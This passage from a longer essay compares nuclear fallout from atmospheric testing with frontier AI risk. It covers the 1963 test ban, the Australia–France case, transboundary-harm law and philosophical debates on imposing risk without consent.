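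Sakharov replied that the tests added hundreds of thousands of victims to the suffering that already existed, "including some in neutral countries and in future generations". He noted that the two world wars had added less than 10% to the death rate of the twentieth century, and nobody thought this made war normal. Kent replied similarly when physicists compared collider risks with the natural risk from asteroids. The comparison with background radiation does show that people far from the test sites had little reason to fear for their own health. But it doesn't show that the total harm was small, because the tests exposed billions of people. Unlike an emigrant, who chooses to move, these people did not choose their exposure.

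A second defence of the tests was that other products of technological progress, such as cars, also kill people. Sakharov answered that cars raise living standards, and that car accidents come from individual carelessness for which someone is legally responsible, while every test does harm. His point about carelessness is weak, because a government that builds more roads can also predict roughly how many people will die on them. His point about benefits is stronger, because most people exposed to traffic also gain from it, whereas a farmer in a neutral country gained nothing obvious from a hydrogen bomb.

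The testing states justified their tests on security grounds. Edward Teller, who had asked in 1942 whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, turned President Eisenhower against a test ban by arguing that more tests would produce clean weapons. In Moscow, Sakharov argued that some of the planned tests were unnecessary, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that they strengthened deterrence. By Sakharov's account, Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The United States and the Soviet Union then detonated bombs totaling 264 megatons in 1961 and 1962, during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. By Sakharov's estimate of the harm per megaton, one 50-megaton Soviet bomb would eventually harm about half a million people.

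If testing helped prevent a nuclear war, people in neutral countries also benefited, because such a war would have spread far more fallout over them. But each side's tests gave the other a reason to test, and Sakharov thought ending the tests would make war less likely. Nobody could prove either view. The testing governments decided which one to act on, and the people in neutral countries who bore part of the harm had no say.

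### The treaty of 1963

American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that carries it out. Underground tests remained legal. Talks on a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections each side would allow to check whether a suspicious tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. Sakharov was among those who urged the Soviet government to leave underground tests out of the ban.

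Years of protest over fallout had helped bring about the treaty, and the Cuban missile crisis had made both sides more willing to sign. According to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), UNSCEAR's first report also provided the scientific basis for the negotiations. Most other states joined the treaty, but they had little power over its terms because any amendment needs the consent of all three original parties.

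France and China refused to join the 1963 test ban treaty. France had first tested a bomb in 1960 and China first tested one in 1964, so both would have given up atmospheric tests just as their programmes were starting. France continued them until 1974 and China until 1980, and together they added 31 megatons. By the time of the treaty, its three original parties had already exploded 409 megatons, or 93% of the eventual atmospheric total. They had therefore done most of the harm before they stopped. They also gave up little, because the treaty still allowed underground tests, of which states have carried out more than 1,800 worldwide.

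The treaty still protected the exposed populations very well. Average doses fell quickly after 1963 and were below 0.006 mSv a year by the 1990s. The treaty set an absolute limit on one kind of exposure, although these populations never won a recognised right to that protection.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

France moved its tests from Algeria to French Polynesia in 1966. It hung most of the bombs from balloons over uninhabited atolls so that less debris fell nearby. Only about 5,000 people lived within 1,000 kilometres of the atolls. But between 1968 and 1976, French tests were the largest source of the strontium-90 that fell on the southern hemisphere.

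In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. Australia claimed that it and every other state had a right to be free of atmospheric nuclear tests by anyone. It also claimed a right to decide whether its people would be exposed to artificial radiation, so that fallout on its territory without its consent would violate its sovereignty. Finally, it claimed that contaminating the open sea and interfering with ships and aircraft there infringed the freedom of the high seas. New Zealand made similar claims and added a right not to suffer harm from fallout, including anxiety among its people.

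Australia's claim that fallout violated its sovereignty was the boldest, because it did not depend on anyone falling ill. If a state may refuse any radioactive particle from abroad, it can veto any foreign test that drops fallout on its territory. Taken literally, the same principle would make smoke from a neighbour's power station unlawful. France refused to appear in court, arguing that the judges had no jurisdiction over its national defence. It had already told Australia that the fallout was negligible and that, without proof of damage, France had broken no rule.

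Australia had itself let Britain carry out 12 atmospheric tests on its territory in the 1950s. This was legally consistent with its claim, because the Australian government had agreed to those tests and not to the French ones. But it had not asked everyone the British tests exposed. IPPNW (2024), a physicians' organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, lists Aboriginal lands among the test sites and finds that testing states generally did not tell residents about the effects. A government's consent may therefore mean very little to the people exposed to the radiation.

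On 22 June 1973 the Court issued an interim order, by eight votes to six, that France avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australia or New Zealand until the cases were decided. The judges held it was enough that the evidence, including UNSCEAR's reports, did not exclude irreparable damage, and they did not find that the tests had caused any damage. France went ahead with its tests that summer and the next. After the test of 17 July 1974, rain brought fallout down on Tahiti, where most French Polynesians lived. The order did not protect them because they lived on French territory.

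During 1974 the French president and his ministers announced several times that that year's series of atmospheric tests would be the last. On 20 December the Court ruled by nine votes to six that the disputes had lapsed. It reasoned that Australia and New Zealand's real aim was to end the tests, and that France had bound itself by publicly promising to end them. Four of the dissenting judges objected that Australia had also asked the Court to declare the tests unlawful, and that such a declaration would still have mattered after the tests stopped.

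France stopped testing in the atmosphere, which was what Australia and New Zealand most wanted, and their case may have contributed. France continued testing underground in the Pacific until 1996. The Court never said whether a state may expose another to a small risk without its consent. That question was left to the law of prevention, which requires states to guard against significant harm across borders.

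### Who received compensation

The Marshallese received the most compensation, although far less than their own tribunal awarded them. In the 1980s their government accepted a settlement with the United States that included a $150 million fund. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal then assessed the damage at more than $2.3 billion, about 15 times the fund. No claimant has been paid in full. According to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*, the tribunal ran out of money in 2009, with awards of $23 million for injury and $2.2 billion for property still unpaid.

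The United States considers the claims settled, though the people of Bikini and Rongelap are still displaced. Fakti.bg's *UN calls on US to provide more aid to Marshall Islands* cites a US figure of more than $600 million for the affected communities, while BenarNews puts it at more than $1 billion after adjusting for inflation. The UN human rights office told the Human Rights Council in October 2026 that the settlement did not cover environmental damage or harm to future generations. The United States did not take part, having left the Council the year before.

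In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for the injuries and losses from Castle Bravo, including those of the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew and the tuna industry, but it did not accept legal liability. It later set up a compensation scheme for some of its citizens who had lived downwind of its Nevada tests. None of the testing states compensated people exposed only to worldwide fallout. Most of the people this fallout will harm are not yet born, and none of them will be able to show that a test caused their cancer. Sakharov wrote in 1958 that the crime could not be punished because nobody could trace a particular death to radiation. According to Norwegian People's Aid, no international body is responsible for helping even the states where tests took place.

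### How far the comparison with AI goes

Fallout is the closest precedent for a risk that a few states impose on everyone through a strategic technology. Nobody could avoid it by staying out of the arms race, and the governments that created it weighed it against their own security. People could also make claims about AI similar to those they made about fallout. Nehru asked for information, the Marshallese asked for an end to the tests or at least for protection, and Australia claimed a right to refuse exposure whether or not it could prove harm.

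Anyone with a detector could measure fallout. Australian scientists could find strontium-90 in Australian milk without French help, and by the 1950s a network of more than 100 stations was collecting fallout in many countries. No such instrument exists for measuring the danger from an AI model, so the claim to information is more urgent for AI than it was for fallout.

If the linear assumption is right, the total harm from fallout was also close to certain. Each person's risk was tiny and largely independent of everyone else's, so the number of deaths over time would be close to the expected number. Someone who approved a large test was in effect approving thousands of deaths, though nobody could say whose, whereas approving a frontier AI system may lead to no deaths or carry an unknown chance of a great many. People who object to AI therefore cannot point to a known toll as Sakharov did.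 The interim order of 1973 helps them somewhat because the judges acted on damage that was only possible, but in that case fallout had already landed on Australian soil.

The nuclear powers could also move their tests underground, which let them keep developing weapons while sparing other countries nearly all of the fallout. The equivalent for AI would be a way to build equally capable systems with a proven limit on the danger to outsiders, such as the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Until developers have such a method, limiting the risk from AI to a comparable degree might mean giving up some capability, which the 1963 treaty did not require of the nuclear powers.

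## Legal duties to states exposed to another state's hazards, 1972 to 2025

In 1974 the International Court of Justice left open whether a state may expose another to a small risk without its consent. Governments had already agreed on a more general principle about transboundary harm, which is harm that activities in one state cause in another. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, which a UN conference on the environment adopted in June 1972, recognises that states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources. It also makes them responsible for ensuring that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of places outside any state, such as the high seas.

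Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration had an older precedent in the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and forests in Washington State, and the tribunal required Canada to see that the damage stopped. However, the tribunal's standard required serious injury and clear and convincing evidence. The American farmers could point to dead crops, but people at risk of harm that has not yet happened have no similar evidence, and Principle 21 contains no procedure to help them. It also was not binding by itself, because it was part of a declaration.

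The Space Liability Convention, also from 1972, went much further for one hazard, objects that fall from space. A state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage the satellite does on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's government has to show that the satellite caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If two satellites collide in orbit, a state pays only if it was at fault. The usual explanation is that satellite operators accept the dangers of spaceflight, while people on the ground have not and cannot protect themselves. A state is also liable when a private company launches from its territory.

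In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under the 1972 Liability Convention, which makes states liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground even if they were not at fault. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid 3 million without admitting liability. *Transboundary harm*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, explains that lawyers distinguish this kind of liability from state responsibility, which arises only when a state breaks a rule. A similar convention for AI would make the United States pay for damage that a Californian company's model did in Peru, however careful the company had been. But it would give Peru no power to stop the company, just as Canada had no right to refuse the satellite's passage overhead.

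### What a state must do before the harm

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) set out a procedure for applying the Stockholm principle. The Commission is a UN body of 34 lawyers who draft possible treaties and write down existing law. The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant transboundary harm to people, property or the environment.

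In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) defines risk as the combination of an accident's probability and the size of the harm. The definition expressly includes a low probability of disastrous harm, such as a dam with a one in 1,000 chance each year of drowning 10,000 people across a border. It would not cover a very low probability of merely significant harm, which is harm that is more than detectable and has a real effect on something like health, industry or farming. States have to tolerate smaller effects from each other, which is hard to reconcile with Australia's claim in 1973 that it could refuse any fallout at all. The Commission gave no figure for how improbable a disaster must be before it stops counting, so it is unclear whether the definition covers a collider with a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth.

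The state where the activity takes place has to take several steps. The last column shows what they would involve if the articles applied to a company that wanted to train a frontier model in the United States.

| Step | What the articles require | For a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | A government permit before the activity begins, and again before any major change | The company could not start without permission from Washington |
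| Assessment | A decision that takes account of possible harm abroad | Officials would have to consider deaths in Lima as well as in Ohio |
| Notification | Sending the assessment and the data behind it to states at risk, then waiting up to six months for replies | Nearly every government in the world would receive the file |
| Consultation | Talks at the request of any state concerned, aimed at a fair balance of interests | Peru could ask for stronger safeguards |
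| Decision | Taking the other states' interests into account if the talks fail | Washington could still license the run |

The exposed states thus have a right to be informed and heard, but the Commission wrote that their right to take part in managing the risk does not include a right to veto the activity. As a partial exception, a state that believes its neighbour should have notified it but did not can demand talks, and the neighbour may then have to suspend the activity for a reasonable period "where appropriate".

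A state can also withhold data that are vital to its national security or would reveal industrial secrets, though it must cooperate in good faith and share as much as it can. For a frontier model, these exceptions could cover the training methods, the security arrangements and many of the results of dangerous-capability tests, which Peru would need to judge the risk.

To find a fair balance, the states weigh the size of the risk, the means of reducing it and the benefits of the activity. They also consider whether alternatives exist and how strictly the exposed state regulates similar activities at home, and they may consider whether that state is willing to help pay for prevention. While the International Law Commission was drafting the articles, some governments asked whether this balancing would weaken the duty of care. According to the Commission's records, its special rapporteur thought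 it would not. But balancing allows a very valuable activity to impose more risk than a trivial one, and developer states expect frontier AI to be extremely valuable.

The duty of care is one of due diligence, so a state must make its best efforts but need not guarantee success. The more dangerous the activity, the more care it must take, and the Commission expects more from rich states with capable governments. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, likewise adjusts the standard to the probability and degree of risk, the state of scientific knowledge and each state's means. When private parties carry out an activity, the government must regulate it properly but need not run it. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical plant polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

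A government also cannot excuse itself by saying that its own law gave it no power to act. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*. At the arbitration in 1872, Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal preferred the stricter standard proposed by the United States and said that a government must change its laws if they are too weak. On that reasoning, the lack of an American licensing law for AI would be evidence against the United States.

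### Whether the articles reach frontier AI

The articles cover a risk if a properly informed observer would have recognised it, even if the company involved underestimates it. A state must also keep looking for new dangers. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. Similarly, an AI model might become dangerous once users connect it to new tools. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a government could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk when many experts consider one possible.

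The harm must also come through the activity's "physical consequences", a condition that is harder for AI to meet. The Commission added this to exclude harm from monetary, social or economic policies. It wanted the harm to follow from the physical nature of the activity, without a policy decision in between. In its example, damage from stored weapons exploding by accident is a physical consequence of storing them, but damage from a government firing them at another country is not, because the government had to decide to fire them.

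On this test, systemic harm from AI, such as economic dependence on a few owners, would fall outside the articles. Misuse resembles firing the stored weapons, because a terrorist must decide to use the model to make a virus. A lawyer for Peru could answer that the Commission was thinking of governments' policy decisions, not of crimes that a good regulator should foresee. A misaligned system is closer to the accidental explosion, because it does harm that nobody decided on. But a lawyer for the developer state could still argue that training only changes numbers in a computer, and that software has no physical property comparable to explosiveness. A broader reading is also possible, since Walton, in *Duties Owed*, applies liability for transboundary harm to cyberattacks, which also do their damage through software.

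The articles are not binding. The General Assembly only "took note" of them, as it later did with the International Law Commission's 2006 principles on compensation, according to Pemmaraju's *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). In 2015 the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on the articles, and states have concluded none since. However, parts of the procedure bind states as customary law, the unwritten law that arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border. It added in 2015 that if the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult its neighbour where that is necessary to decide on safeguards. Both cases concerned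 rivers shared by the two states, so a court could still decide that these duties do not extend to AI.

### The Court's opinion on nuclear weapons

In December 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, giving the Court a chance to rule on a risk to the whole world. In its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, the Court confirmed that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. But it did not think that environmental treaties had taken away any state's right of self-defence. It therefore treated environmental damage as only one factor a state must consider when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate.

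The judges split seven to seven on the main question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not say whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when the survival of the state defending itself was at stake. A country on another continent could lose its harvests and much of its population to the same war, and the opinion does not settle whether its survival would count against that of the state using the weapons.

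The Court also declined to rule on deterrence, the policy of keeping nuclear weapons to discourage attack. That policy exposes other countries to the chance of a nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist, so it resembles AI development more closely than a nuclear attack does. The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations, which the nuclear powers have not done in the three decades since.

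### A ban without the nuclear powers

The nuclear powers had always discussed nuclear weapons as a matter of their own security, which gave other states little standing. In 2013 and 2014 three states without the weapons, Norway, Mexico and Austria, took a different approach and each held a conference on what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Participants heard that no government or aid agency could cope with the victims of even one explosion in a populated area. The physicians' organisation IPPNW estimated in 2013 that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the climate, damage harvests and put two billion people at risk of starvation. Most of those people would live far from the fighting, so every government had a direct interest in the subject, whether or not it had nuclear weapons or powerful allies.

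Austria then invited other governments to pledge to work for a legal ban, and more than 120 did. They took the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a majority could act, because the UN's usual disarmament forum requires consensus, which would have let any nuclear power block them. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The nuclear-armed states stayed away, and the United States, Britain and France announced the same day that they did not intend ever to join, arguing that the treaty ignored the security reasons for deterrence.

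The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in January 2021. It prohibits its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also requires them to help victims and clean up contaminated land. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a very important and unique feature in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). But these duties fall first on the states where the victims live, because none of the states that tested the weapons on other people's land has joined. Kazakhstan, for example, must help the victims of Soviet tests, though it can ask other members for support.

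When the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons opened on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The world still had more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the president of the General Assembly expected that number to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February. The conference's president came from South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them decades before the ban treaty existed. Delegates also raised the use of AI in nuclear command systems, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

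The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has so far not removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons less acceptable over time, as earlier bans did for landmines, and five years in force is too short a time to rule that out. By contrast, the 1963 test ban quickly reduced everyone's exposure to fallout, even though three nuclear powers wrote it largely for their own reasons. The states at risk wrote the 2017 treaty themselves and had the say they wanted, but the risk to them is no lower. A treaty on AI among states that do not build frontier systems would have the same weakness unless it also gave them some leverage over the developer states.

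### Whether states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, without a new treaty. They begin with the precautionary principle. Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. States first applied the principle to the environment and later to food safety, chemicals and biotechnology. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it now covers dangerous technology in general, including AI.

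Druzin and colleagues then turn to the right to life, which is protected by human rights treaties and which they also regard as customary law. A state must not kill people arbitrarily, and it must also protect them from threats by others. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to act on "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody has yet died. Human rights law doesn't bind AI companies directly, but it obliges governments to regulate them. The European Court of Human Rights has held that regulation of dangerous activities must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues combine the two ideas, arguing that if a threat to life is grave enough, a state must regulate it even while scientists disagree about whether it is real.

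This route avoids the problem of physical consequences, since the right to life covers threats of any kind. It also requires no proof that an AI catastrophe is likely. But each part of the argument is open to challenge.

Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of international law, but they also cite much of the evidence against this. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making it customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, whom they also cite, limits it to the environment. The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change gives precaution a larger role in the care that states owe, but it too concerns the environment.

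Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires a government to act or only permits it to. If it only permits action, Peru could still ban a risky AI product and defend the ban against a trade complaint without first proving that the product was dangerous. But the ban would not protect Peruvians from a system running in California.

The argument may not need the principle to have this status. The seabed chamber treated precaution as part of due diligence, which already applied where there were "plausible indications of potential risks". Under the Commission's commentary on the 2001 articles, a state may likewise have to take precautions before the science is certain. A writer at the legal forum Just Security concludes more modestly, from due diligence alone, that states arguably have a duty to take care over AI agents that could harm people abroad.

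None of this establishes how strict the regulation must be. John McGinnis, an American law professor, objects that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts do not agree that it threatens human existence. Druzin and colleagues reply that "cost-effective" means choosing the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, not asking whether the protection is worth its cost. They add that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of precaution, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good reply to someone who wants no regulation at all. But a government cannot look for the cheapest way to reach a level of protection until someone has chosen that level, and the precautionary principle does not set a limit on risk.

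Whether states owe duties to people abroad is the most important question for the exposed populations, but Druzin and colleagues give it only a short passage. They rely mainly on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the harmful activity takes place inside it. They say that this "clearly" applies to AI. But the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, which the court interprets. It has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but maintains that the covenant protects only people within its territory. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. The Human Rights Committee interprets the covenant more broadly, holding that a state owes duties to people abroad whose lives its activities affect directly and foreseeably.

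In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a climate change case that six young people from Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. It rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first, and the other complaints because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The court was reluctant to accept that a state owes human rights duties to anyone in the world whom its emissions may affect. The same concern would arise for AI, which also puts everyone at risk. A developer state could therefore accept that it must protect its own citizens from AI but deny that it owes the same to people in Nairobi. Regulation to protect its own citizens might also protect people in Nairobi, but only from the dangers both groups face.

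In a 1998 case about a threat to a particular family, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police had known, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to life. Few claims about AI could pass that test before it was too late. Druzin and colleagues point out that the court has been less demanding about dangerous activities, such as a Turkish rubbish tip where methane exploded and a Russian reservoir that flooded people's homes. Those precedents only partly support their argument, because engineers already understood how methane explodes and reservoirs flood. They also cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands.

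A state claiming compensation after a catastrophe would face a different difficulty, which is proving causation. According to International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), the state must usually show that the harm would not have happened without the conduct it complains of, and that the link between them is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Suppose a man starts an epidemic after asking an American model for help. Peru would have to show that he would have failed without the model, and that his own crime did not break the link to the United States. Much of the evidence would be in the AI company's records. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars have paid far less attention to compensation and liability for AI harm across borders than to preventing it.

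Druzin and colleagues would solve the problem of evidence by making developers prove a system is safe before they sell it. They cite Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented in New Zealand's 1995 attempt to reopen its nuclear case. He argued that the party creating a danger often holds the information about it and should therefore bear the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that this view lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden. The Commission's commentary is a little more favorable to exposed states, because under it the state where the activity takes place is expected to carry the greater burden of showing that it took proper care.

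A complaint about lack of care is easier to prove if Peru brings it before any catastrophe. Peru then has to show that a properly informed observer would see a serious risk, and that the developer state did less about it than a good government should. It can argue both from public evidence, such as expert surveys and the laws that a country has or has not passed. But Peru would have trouble finding a court, because the United States and China do not accept the International Court's general jurisdiction, and neither allows individuals to bring complaints to the Human Rights Committee. The General Assembly can still ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI without their consent, as it did on nuclear weapons and climate change.

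## Consent, veto and the right to a say, 1974 to 2025

Under the Commission's articles, exposed states can hear about a hazard and object to it, but none of them has a veto. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether individuals have a stronger right not to be put in danger without their consent. Much of that debate starts from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), which defends rights that no government may override for the general good.

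Nozick pictured a person's rights as a boundary around her, and asked why others should not cross it whenever they pay her enough to leave her no worse off. Part of his answer is that she would lose the chance to bargain over the price. Suppose a farmer would pay up to $1,000 to drive his cattle across a neighbour's field, and she would accept $200. If he crosses first and pays her $200 afterwards, she is no worse off, but he keeps the whole benefit, when she could have bargained for a share if he had asked. The rest of his answer is that people would fear some crossings even if they knew they would be paid. Suppose a man announces that he may break a woman's arm next month and will pay her $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 fully makes up for a broken arm, she will spend the month afraid, and nobody will pay her for that fear if he picks another victim.

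Nozick also opposed banning every boundary crossing without prior consent, because sometimes nobody can identify or reach the victims in advance, and a ban would give up large benefits.

Risk made the problem harder, because it was unclear how small a chance of killing someone would still violate her rights. Nozick considered setting a threshold of expected harm at which a risk violates a person's rights. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates a person's rights, so the threshold would have to be a penny's worth of expected harm. For a life valued at $10 million, that is a one in a billion chance of death. He could not imagine a principled way for the tradition to set the threshold anywhere else.

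Nozick then set out three ways to treat a risky act. A society can forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates those he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes, whether or not he harms them. For deadly risks, the third option has the advantage of paying people while they are alive to collect. Nozick noticed that the second could do the same if a person sold, while alive, the right to whatever her estate would receive if the risk killed her. No buyer would survive an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, so the developer would have to pay beforehand. If a system had a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing everyone, and each life was valued at $1 million, its developer would owe every person on Earth $10 a year, or about $80 billion a year in total.

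Endörfer, a philosopher who writes on risk, expects compensation to be important in any compromise between banning highly beneficial activities and allowing them freely. Compensation suits car accidents, where an insurer can pay most of the victims. But Hayenhjelm argues in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that no one could realistically repair.

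A ban also burdens the people it restricts, and Nozick asked who should bear that burden. He thought that if the law stops an epileptic from driving, the people it makes safer owe him compensation, such as taxi fares, because not driving puts him at a serious disadvantage. But he thought that people who live near a factory owe its owner nothing for stopping him from using a very risky process. Frontier AI companies are much more like the factory owner, so the exposed populations would not have to compensate them for profits lost to a risk limit.

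### A log on the highway

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, doubted that a risk by itself infringes anyone's rights. In her example, a man clearing his land throws a log onto the public highway. If a walker trips over it and breaks an arm, the man has infringed the walker's right not to be harmed. If nobody trips, it is less clear whether he has infringed the rights of someone who takes that road to work every day, or of someone in Hong Kong who might have flown in and walked there. Thomson did not want a theory in which the man wrongs everyone in the universe who could have reached the log.

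Limiting the right to high risks did not satisfy her. It is unclear how high a risk would have to be to count. There is also no single risk to measure, because a fall over a log could cause a bruise or a broken neck.

Thomson still thought the man had acted wrongly, mainly because throwing logs onto the highway is illegal. The law exists partly because the highway would be far more dangerous if everyone could dump debris there. If the town had set aside a stretch of road for debris, the man would have done nothing wrong by using it, even if somebody chose to walk there every day.

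On this account, the rules in force largely settle which small risks people may impose on one another, so it matters who makes the rules. The walker can complain to the town council or vote against it. If the town had licensed dumping on a road that mostly served the next town, people there would have a complaint that does not arise in Thomson's example. The exposed populations are in the next town's position with frontier AI.

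Even if a risk is not a harm, imposing it may wrong someone. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) discusses the legal philosopher Stephen Perry, who thinks that talk of risk reflects how little people know. Suppose a toxin makes a quarter of the workers in a factory ill. Each worker already either is or isn't susceptible, and the 25% figure adds nothing to that fact. The Trinity test fits this view well, because the air could never have caught fire. But Perry also holds that people have an interest in the security of their lives, as well as in staying alive, and that rights can protect this interest. People in 1945 could therefore still object that, given the evidence at the time, the physicists had gambled with their lives.

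### The paralysis problem

Nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid driving. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the even milder example of making toast, which has a chance of perhaps one in billions of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. The neighbour still has no right to stop it.

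An obvious solution is to say that only risks above some threshold violate rights. Smith sets the threshold at one in 500,000 for the sake of argument and tests it on several cases.

| Act | Risk to each person exposed | Above the threshold? | Is the act wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making toast | One in billions | No | No |
| Firing one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of them loaded, at a sleeping stranger | 1 in 600,000 | No | Yes |
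| Dumping a toxic chemical in a pond shared with one neighbour | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Dumping it in a river with a million people downstream | 1 in 1,000,000 | No | Yes |

The figure of one in 600,000 comes from a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. A threshold would allow a man to fire it at a stranger for fun. It would also favour dumping the chemical in the river over dumping it in the pond, even though the river option is more than 60% likely to harm at least one person. A threshold for each person also ignores whether the risk is correlated, and treats a one in a million risk to a single stranger the same as a one in a million risk to humanity.

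The pond and river come from McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997). McCarthy keeps the right against all risk but lets good reasons outweigh it. A man who suddenly falls ill may take a drug he needs from someone else's large supply if there is no time to ask. He infringes the owner's right but does nothing wrong. Likewise, someone who makes toast infringes his neighbour's right but is justified. Smith replies that a right that gives way to a wish for toast cannot be worth much. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm finds serious practical problems both with thresholds and with a duty to compensate for every infringement. He concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

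Smith proposes measuring some risks by how abnormal the harm would be instead of how probable it is. A fatal toaster fire would need a special explanation, such as faulty wiring. A shot from the loaded revolver would need none, because somebody had to be unlucky eventually. Frontier AI is hard to place on this scale. When a bridge collapses, engineers look for what went wrong, because they understand why bridges normally stand. Developers understand much less about why a model behaves well, so if a model did great harm, there might be no particular fault to find.

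Steigleder offers a more useful test. He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of serious harm without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. He distinguishes risks that would harm people's well-being too much if everyone were free to impose them from risks that would restrict people's freedom too much if they were forbidden. Driving and making toast are in the second group. The paralysis problem is therefore a good objection to a right against all risk, but it is a poor defence of frontier AI. A risk limit for frontier AI would directly restrict only a handful of companies, though their customers might lose some benefits.

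The usual justification for driving also works less well for AI. As Nozick reports, Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to a pool of normal risks, in which each person may endanger others a little and accepts the same from them. Hansson later built a fuller theory of fair exchange on a similar idea. Most adults who face danger from cars also drive or ride in them. But hardly anyone in Lima trains a frontier model, so people there bear the risk without a matching freedom to impose risk on others. Nozick saw a similar unfairness even in Fried's pool, because children who die in accidents never get to impose risks themselves.

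### From one patient to large groups

Medicine has a well-developed practice of asking people before putting them at risk. A doctor explains the likely benefits and dangers of a treatment, and the treatment goes ahead only if the patient agrees. In the 1980s, writers on engineering ethics proposed a similar practice for new technology.

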